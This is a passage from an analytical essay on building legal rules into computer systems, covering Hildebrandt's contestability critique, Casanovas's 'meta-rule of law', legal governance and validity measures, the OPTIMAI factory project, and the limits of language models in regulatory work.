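Bouche-Pillon and colleagues extract the rules by hand and plan to use language models for this later. In 2024, Casanovas and colleagues accepted the use of such models to build regulatory systems, provided that people use them "in a controlled manner". They also quoted a 2018 review, according to which fully automatic extraction of legal norms was not expected in the near future. Language models have improved greatly since then and could greatly reduce the work of writing and updating rules. A model might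 also produce a sensible assessment of whether a lost laptop puts anyone at risk. The company would still be responsible for acting on that assessment, and the data protection authority could disagree with it.

### Can people contest the result?

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt is more concerned with whether people can challenge a program than with whether it interprets the law correctly. In *Legal Protection by Design*, she uses "legal by design" to mean translating legal norms into code so that compliance becomes automatic or semi-automatic. She considers the phrase a contradiction, because legal norms need interpretation and people must be able to argue about them and even disobey them. She calls a rule that nobody can disobey "discipline or administration". "Legal protection by design" instead means building systems so that people keep the protection that law gives them. For example,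 developers might have to publish their code, because people can contest a program's output properly only if someone can test the program.

Other scholars have similar doubts. In *Regulation by design*, Prifti, Morley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 174 articles and found a line of criticism that rigid, compliance-oriented design often reduces legal protection.

The objection applies more to forms of LCbD that enforce rules than to those that only report violations. When Regorous reports a violation, the company can dispute the rule or ignore the report. But the 2017 survey lists enforcement as an advantage of compliance by design, because compliance is "not only detected, but actually enforced". For example, a bank form that will not open an account without a phone number enforces that requirement, and the customer cannot argue with the form.

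LCtD partly addresses Hildebrandt's concern. It treats interpretation as part of compliance and expects a model to come with the reasons behind it. The tools could also help, since LegalRuleML links each rule to its source and Regorous lists the rules and tasks behind a failed check. However, these explanations go to the people who run the process. In the banking example, managers choose an interpretation and designers build it in, while customers have no part in the decision. The survey mentions public accountability and the relation between citizens and the law, but it proposes no way for the people affected to see the rule, correct a fact or obtain a new decision. In 2024, Casanovas and colleagues still listed combining human interpretation with real-time checking as an open challenge. LCtD therefore identifies the problem of contestability and provides some of what a solution would need,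 but does not yet solve it.

A solution would need a procedure for contesting decisions. Prifti and colleagues mention one proposal, "contestability by design", which would let people challenge design choices at every stage before the decision they want to contest. Before the police received the old convictions, Person A would also need to find out which exclusion the program had applied and have an official reconsider it.

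## The meta-rule of law and legal governance

Many legal systems already give people like Person A a right to have an official reconsider a decision. Casanovas uses the term "meta-rule of law" for making such rights work inside computer systems as well as in offices and courts. He came to the idea from a narrower subject, machine-readable licences for digital goods.

### From digital licences to rights

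Companies write these licences in rights expression languages, formal vocabularies for what a user may, must or must not do with a file. Casanovas (2015), in *Conceptualisation of Rights and Meta-Rule of Law for the Web of Data*, traced the languages back to the early 1990s and to companies that wanted to control how customers used their products. A customer with a self-enforcing licence may do only what the company has expressly permitted, whereas people may ordinarily do whatever the law does not forbid.

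Films rented from Apple's iTunes disappeared thirty days after download, so some customers got around the limit by setting their computer's clock twenty years ahead, renting a film and then setting the clock back. Apple closed that loophole, but in 2009 it dropped copy protection from its music files.

Casanovas was more interested in two open alternatives. Creative Commons offers authors a choice of standard licences, each with separate versions for lawyers, ordinary readers and machines. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) lets publishers assemble their own policies from permissions, prohibitions and duties. For example, a photo archive could permit copying, prohibit commercial use and require users to name the photographer. Few publishers had adopted such tools by then. Casanovas cited Schmachtenberg, Bizer and Paulheim, who found in 2014 that only about 10% of linked datasets had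 machine-readable licensing information.

He also saw a limit to these languages. He wrote that "nothing guarantees" that an ODRL rule works democratically or respects constitutional values. The photo archive could prohibit a quotation that copyright law allows, and a program would still apply the prohibition. Casanovas compared automated rights and duties to Lego bricks, and the meta-rule of law was meant to answer his question of how people would have to arrange them to make something legal.

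### A changing definition

In 2015 Casanovas used "meta-rule of law" to mean both a new layer of regulation and a goal. The layer consisted of standards, protocols and rules that companies and communities write in computer languages. The goal was to restrain arbitrary power over data. A rule can belong to the layer and still conflict with the goal, as an unfair film licence does.

This goal became the definition of the meta-rule of law in *Linked Democracy*, a book by Poblet, Casanovas and Rodríguez-Doncel about using linked data to support democratic participation. In the chapter *Legal Linked Data Ecosystems and the Rule of Law*, Poblet (2019) defined it as embedding the principles of the substantive rule of law in the web of linked data. She called this a design ideal and not a fact.

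*Law, Socio-Legal Governance, the Internet of Things, and Industry 4.0* (Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi, 2022) redefined the meta-rule of law primarily as the extension of the rule of law's protections beyond the nation state. *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, returned to a definition based on computer systems. It defined the meta-rule of law as the protections of the substantive rule of law, embedded in computer systems through formal languages, and left out national borders. A Spanish hospital that builds Spanish patients' rights into its records system therefore satisfies the 2025 definition but not the primary meaning given in 2022, because it extends no protections beyond Spain.

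The prefix "meta" has caused some confusion as well. The 2025 chapter explains that it means "beyond", not "about". This distinguishes the idea from meta-regulation, meaning rules about making rules, such as a government's duty to consult the public before it legislates. In 2022 the team had compared the term to "metadata", but the comparison does little to clarify it, because metadata is data about other data.

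The meta-rule of law also differs from Rules as Code, a movement of civil servants and entrepreneurs in New Zealand, Australia, Canada, France and elsewhere who want governments to draft and publish law in computer languages. Rules as Code starts from legislation, while the meta-rule of law starts from rights, draws on other sources besides legislation, and includes the institutions around a program. Casanovas and his co-authors particularly reject a claim by the consultancy Gartner that machine-readable legislation eliminates room for interpretation.

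### The argument and its weak points

The case for the meta-rule of law begins with a change in what the law has to regulate. According to Casanovas and colleagues, people and machines now produce "hybrid" behaviour, neither purely human nor purely computational, at a speed and volume that courts and regulators have never had to handle. But the law has long dealt with machines by making people responsible for them, as the GDPR does with controllers, and the team accepts that questions of liability and accountability remain valid. The change may therefore be mostly in speed and volume, which is a less dramatic claim but still leaves a serious problem of enforcement.

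The next premise is that state law acts too late and applies only within national borders. United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* supports the first half, arguing that law typically acts after harm has happened while governance influences design beforehand, but it also warns that governance without legal authority often cannot be enforced. The premise is only partly true of current law. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before risky processing starts, and it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

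From these premises, the team concludes that designers must build rights into systems. This does not follow automatically, because a government could instead speed up enforcement by hiring more inspectors and judges. Casanovas and his co-authors maintain that more laws and regulators will not solve the problem, but they do not compare the two options. Someone must also decide which version of a right to build in. As Poblet notes, privacy and data protection are fundamental rights in Europe but not in the United States. A global platform that adopts one version will give some of its users either less protection than their own law requires or more than their legislators chose.

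Finally, code alone is not enough, so institutions have to take part. This argument is convincing, but it brings back the human institutions whose slowness was part of the problem. In their 2024 position paper, Casanovas and colleagues wanted to give citizens controls instead of relying only on state oversight. Citizens would then need the time and knowledge to use them.

### Four sources of rules

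To decide what to build in, the team uses a diagram with two axes. The vertical axis is binding power, the capacity to enforce a rule. The horizontal axis is social dialogue, which includes negotiation, mediation and agreement. Around these axes are the four sources of rules that served as headings in the compliance surveys, each with its own kind of compliance and its own measure of success:

| Source | Examples | Kind of compliance | Measure |
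|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law | Statutes, court decisions | Abidance | Enforceability |
| Policies | A company's or agency's management rules | Conformance | Efficiency |
| Soft law | Non-binding standards, codes of conduct | Accordance | Effectiveness |
| Ethics | Principles such as transparency | Congruence | Fairness |

The diagram also has three dimensions. The social dimension is what people do and expect, the legal dimension is the rules that apply to them, and the computational dimension is the languages and programs that connect the two. In 2019 the third dimension was called "linguistic" and referred to the languages of the web.

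The boundaries between the sources are loose. Poblet points out that a corporate policy can bind people more tightly in practice than some statutes. An employee who ignores the company's password policy may lose access to the computer the same day, while a breach of data protection law may go unnoticed for years. The diagram is therefore more useful as a checklist to help designers look beyond statutes than as a theory of what law is. It offers no guidance on what to do when, for instance, an efficient policy is unfair.

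### Governing from the middle and from inside

The team uses "legal governance" to mean all the processes that create a sustainable regulatory ecosystem reflecting the basic legal concepts of a democracy. The ecosystem includes everyone who makes, applies or follows the rules, from legislators and judges to companies and consumers. It becomes a smart legal ecosystem when legal compliance is partly built into machines and checked in real time.

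The team describes two approaches to building one. The middle-out approach looks for arrangements between top-down legislation and bottom-up self-regulation. It comes from AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics whose 2019 report on governance Pagallo, Casanovas and others wrote. The report recommended 14 actions in three groups:

- forms of engagement, such as special zones for testing AI under relaxed rules;
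- top-down "no-regrets" actions, such as educational programmes on the impact of AI;
- middle-out coordination, such as letting users benchmark AI products on the market.

SMART, the name of its governance model, stands for scalable, modular, adaptable, reflexive and technologically savvy. Almost any regulator would want these qualities, and the team admits that the elements of the accompanying toolkit cannot all be present at once or equally mature.

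Casanovas and his co-authors argue that outsiders cannot adequately check real-time data flows. Under their inside-out approach, checks must therefore start within the system and then extend to external supervisors, with the courts as a last resort. In a factory, for example, a program could block an unauthorised transfer of a worker's data before an inspector learned of it. However, the company running the factory would then control the first check and probably much of the evidence available to the inspector.

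### What makes an ecosystem valid

The team wants to be able to test whether such an ecosystem is legal. For this it uses several kinds of validity, and it has defined them differently over the years:

| Kind | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | An official body enacted the rules | People accept the shared framework | Positive law, which may include ethical values and fundamental rights |
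| Empirical | Not listed | How far people have implemented the model | Measured compliance above a threshold |
| Composite | Official rules, negotiation, stakeholder governance and ethics combined | A statistical index of compliance | The result of a composite indicator |
| Formal | The product of writing rules in a formal language | Internal consistency | Logical consistency and semantic cohesion |
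| Ecological | How far the rules are anchored in a particular setting | Emerges from the other four | The product of the other four |

Ecological validity, a term from psychology, was one of four kinds of validity in 2019 and has since become the overall result. This change is reasonable, since rules can be consistent and officially enacted while everyone ignores them. The change to positive validity is more awkward. A regulation that parliament has passed but most people reject would have positive validity under the 2019 definition but not under the 2024 one.

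The 2024 version also seems to count empirical validity twice, first as part of composite validity and again when ecological validity combines composite and empirical validity. The team calls this combination a "tuple", which is a list of values and not a formula, so it is unclear whether excellent formal validity could make up for a system's poor compliance.

### Three steps in a smart factory

The team's main example is OPTIMAI, an EU project to help factories avoid defective products. One of its three pilots checks quality with a network of sensors on the production line. Another gives workers augmented reality glasses that display information about their surroundings. The third uses digital twins, which are virtual copies of a production process.

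Engineers describe such a factory as having two loops of information, one between the machines and the cloud and another between the supervisors' terminals and the cloud. Casanovas and colleagues want to add a third, normative loop that checks legality as the data flow. Their method for building and validating it has three steps:

1. Select the relevant rules from the four sources.
2. Interpret them through legal compliance through design, with ethics as an intermediate filter, and embed what can be formalised in the system.
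3. Build a causal model of what makes compliance more or less likely, and test the system against it.

The glasses can illustrate how this might work, although the details here are invented. In the first step, lawyers collect data protection and employment law, the company's policy on recordings, technical standards and the principle of transparency. In the second, they decide whether managers may use the recordings to compare how fast people work. If not, engineers can block managers' access. In the third, the team might find that detailed logs discourage misuse by managers but also make workers reluctant to wear the glasses. The causal model would include both effects and estimate the strength of each.

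The third step could add the most to earlier work on compliance. Regorous can report a violation, but a causal model could help explain why it happened.

The team's examples show how difficult the second step is. One rule is that the employer should not infringe the employment rights of workers at the pilot sites. Another prohibits direct and indirect discrimination on grounds that include age, religion and trade union membership. The authors think such rules can be only partly formalised. A program can easily leave union membership out of its data, but it may still disadvantage union members through something that correlates with membership, such as the shifts they work.

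OPTIMAI also uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. They can show that a transaction took place as agreed but, as the authors point out, this does not make the transaction legal, so a further check is necessary.

The evidence from the pilots is thin. In the 2024 position paper, the team introduced no metrics or code and wrote that the model "could be" tested in OPTIMAI. In the 2025 chapter, they wrote that it "is being tested, refined, and optimized", but gave no measurements and still listed metrics among the things required. The project's legal reports are confidential, although Emma Teodoro and Andrea Guillén published a workshop paper on its ethical and legal aspects. The chapter also states that OPTIMAI "generates" a smart legal ecosystem, which is harder to support than the concession,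 made shortly before, that no legal system can yet fully operate in this way.

### Legality by degrees

Even with good metrics, many lawyers would object to measuring legality. In the usual view, a rule either belongs to the legal system or does not, and a judge cannot declare it 70% valid. If a factory handles 95% of its workers' data lawfully, the workers whose data make up the other 5% still have a complaint, despite the good overall score.

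Poblet replies that the two views are compatible. Lawyers can keep using the ordinary notion for individual rules, while the graded notion applies to a whole regulatory system. The system becomes valid once its enforceability, efficiency, effectiveness and fairness reach thresholds set in advance. This answers the objection about the judge because individual rules are not graded.

But according to the 2025 chapter, people decide the threshold for compliance when they implement the model, which could let a company help set the standard for its own system. There is also no composite indicator of legal validity, apart from a preliminary attempt by Ciambra and Casanovas, and the team found this absence "surprising" in 2024. A score of this kind could help to compare systems or find weak points. It would be less misleading as a measure of governance quality than of legality, because people normally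 expect "legal" to mean that nobody has broken the law.

### Who answers for negotiated rules?

The sociologist Wolf Heydebrand raises a more political objection, which the team discusses in its 2022 article. He describes governance as informal, flexible strategies that rely on bargaining and negotiation. In his account, the general and public rules of the nineteenth century gave way to the regulatory state of the twentieth, and negotiation now challenges both, which benefits corporate and transnational interests. Informal networks make many decisions and, by definition, cannot be held accountable to elected or otherwise legitimate bodies.

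This applies quite directly to legal governance, with its stakeholders, dialogue and soft law. Casanovas and his co-authors reply that Heydebrand's history is too broad and that his notion of a substantive rule of law leaves out its essential part, the protection of fundamental rights. They propose to keep that protection as a framework for negotiation. They concede, however, that it would be unwise to ignore the danger of equating corporate and government regulation. Poblet similarly insists on keeping public and private governance separate.

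The reply limits what stakeholders may agree on, but it leaves open who takes part and who is accountable for the result. If a manufacturer, a software supplier and a legal partner agree that recordings from the glasses are acceptable, the workers may formally have fundamental rights but no part in the decision. They could still go to court, but they would first need to know what the others had agreed. Confidential legal reports make that harder. A stronger reply would give the people affected a vote or a veto, or at least require the partners to publish their reasons.

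### AI risks and language models

Casanovas's *From AI Risks to Legal and Ethical AI Governance* (2025) applies legal governance to AI in general. It divides AI risks into inertial, disruptive and fundamental ones, which call for different but complementary approaches. To deal with them, Casanovas considers it essential to have both legal governance and value engineering, which broadly means designing systems around chosen values. The AI Act, by contrast, mainly ranks uses of AI by how risky they are. Casanovas's three types need clear criteria to be useful in practice, because one risk can seem to fit all of them. A biased hiring program, for example, continues an old form of discrimination, disrupts the way companies recruit and affects a fundamental right.

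Casanovas and Noriega (2026) continued this work in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* with a network of legal concepts for the risks of autonomous systems. They had earlier distinguished five levels of autonomy. Machines at the first level, such as robot vacuum cleaners, make decisions within one well-defined task. Systems at the fifth level, which they believed had not yet been reached, would have general human intelligence.

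Generative AI could also help to build regulatory systems, for instance by analysing large collections of legal material. The 2025 chapter warns that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can reproduce institutional biases from their training data, and that the rule of law depends on each country's culture and institutions. A model trained mostly on American sources might treat privacy as a consumer preference, although it is a fundamental right in Europe. The chapter suggests "semantic injection", which roughly means supplying the model with structured legal concepts, and close monitoring of prompts and fine-tuning. A European lawyer would probably notice the mistake about privacy, but a mistake about an obscure exception in a country's employment law could go unnoticed, enter the system's rules and affect every worker there.
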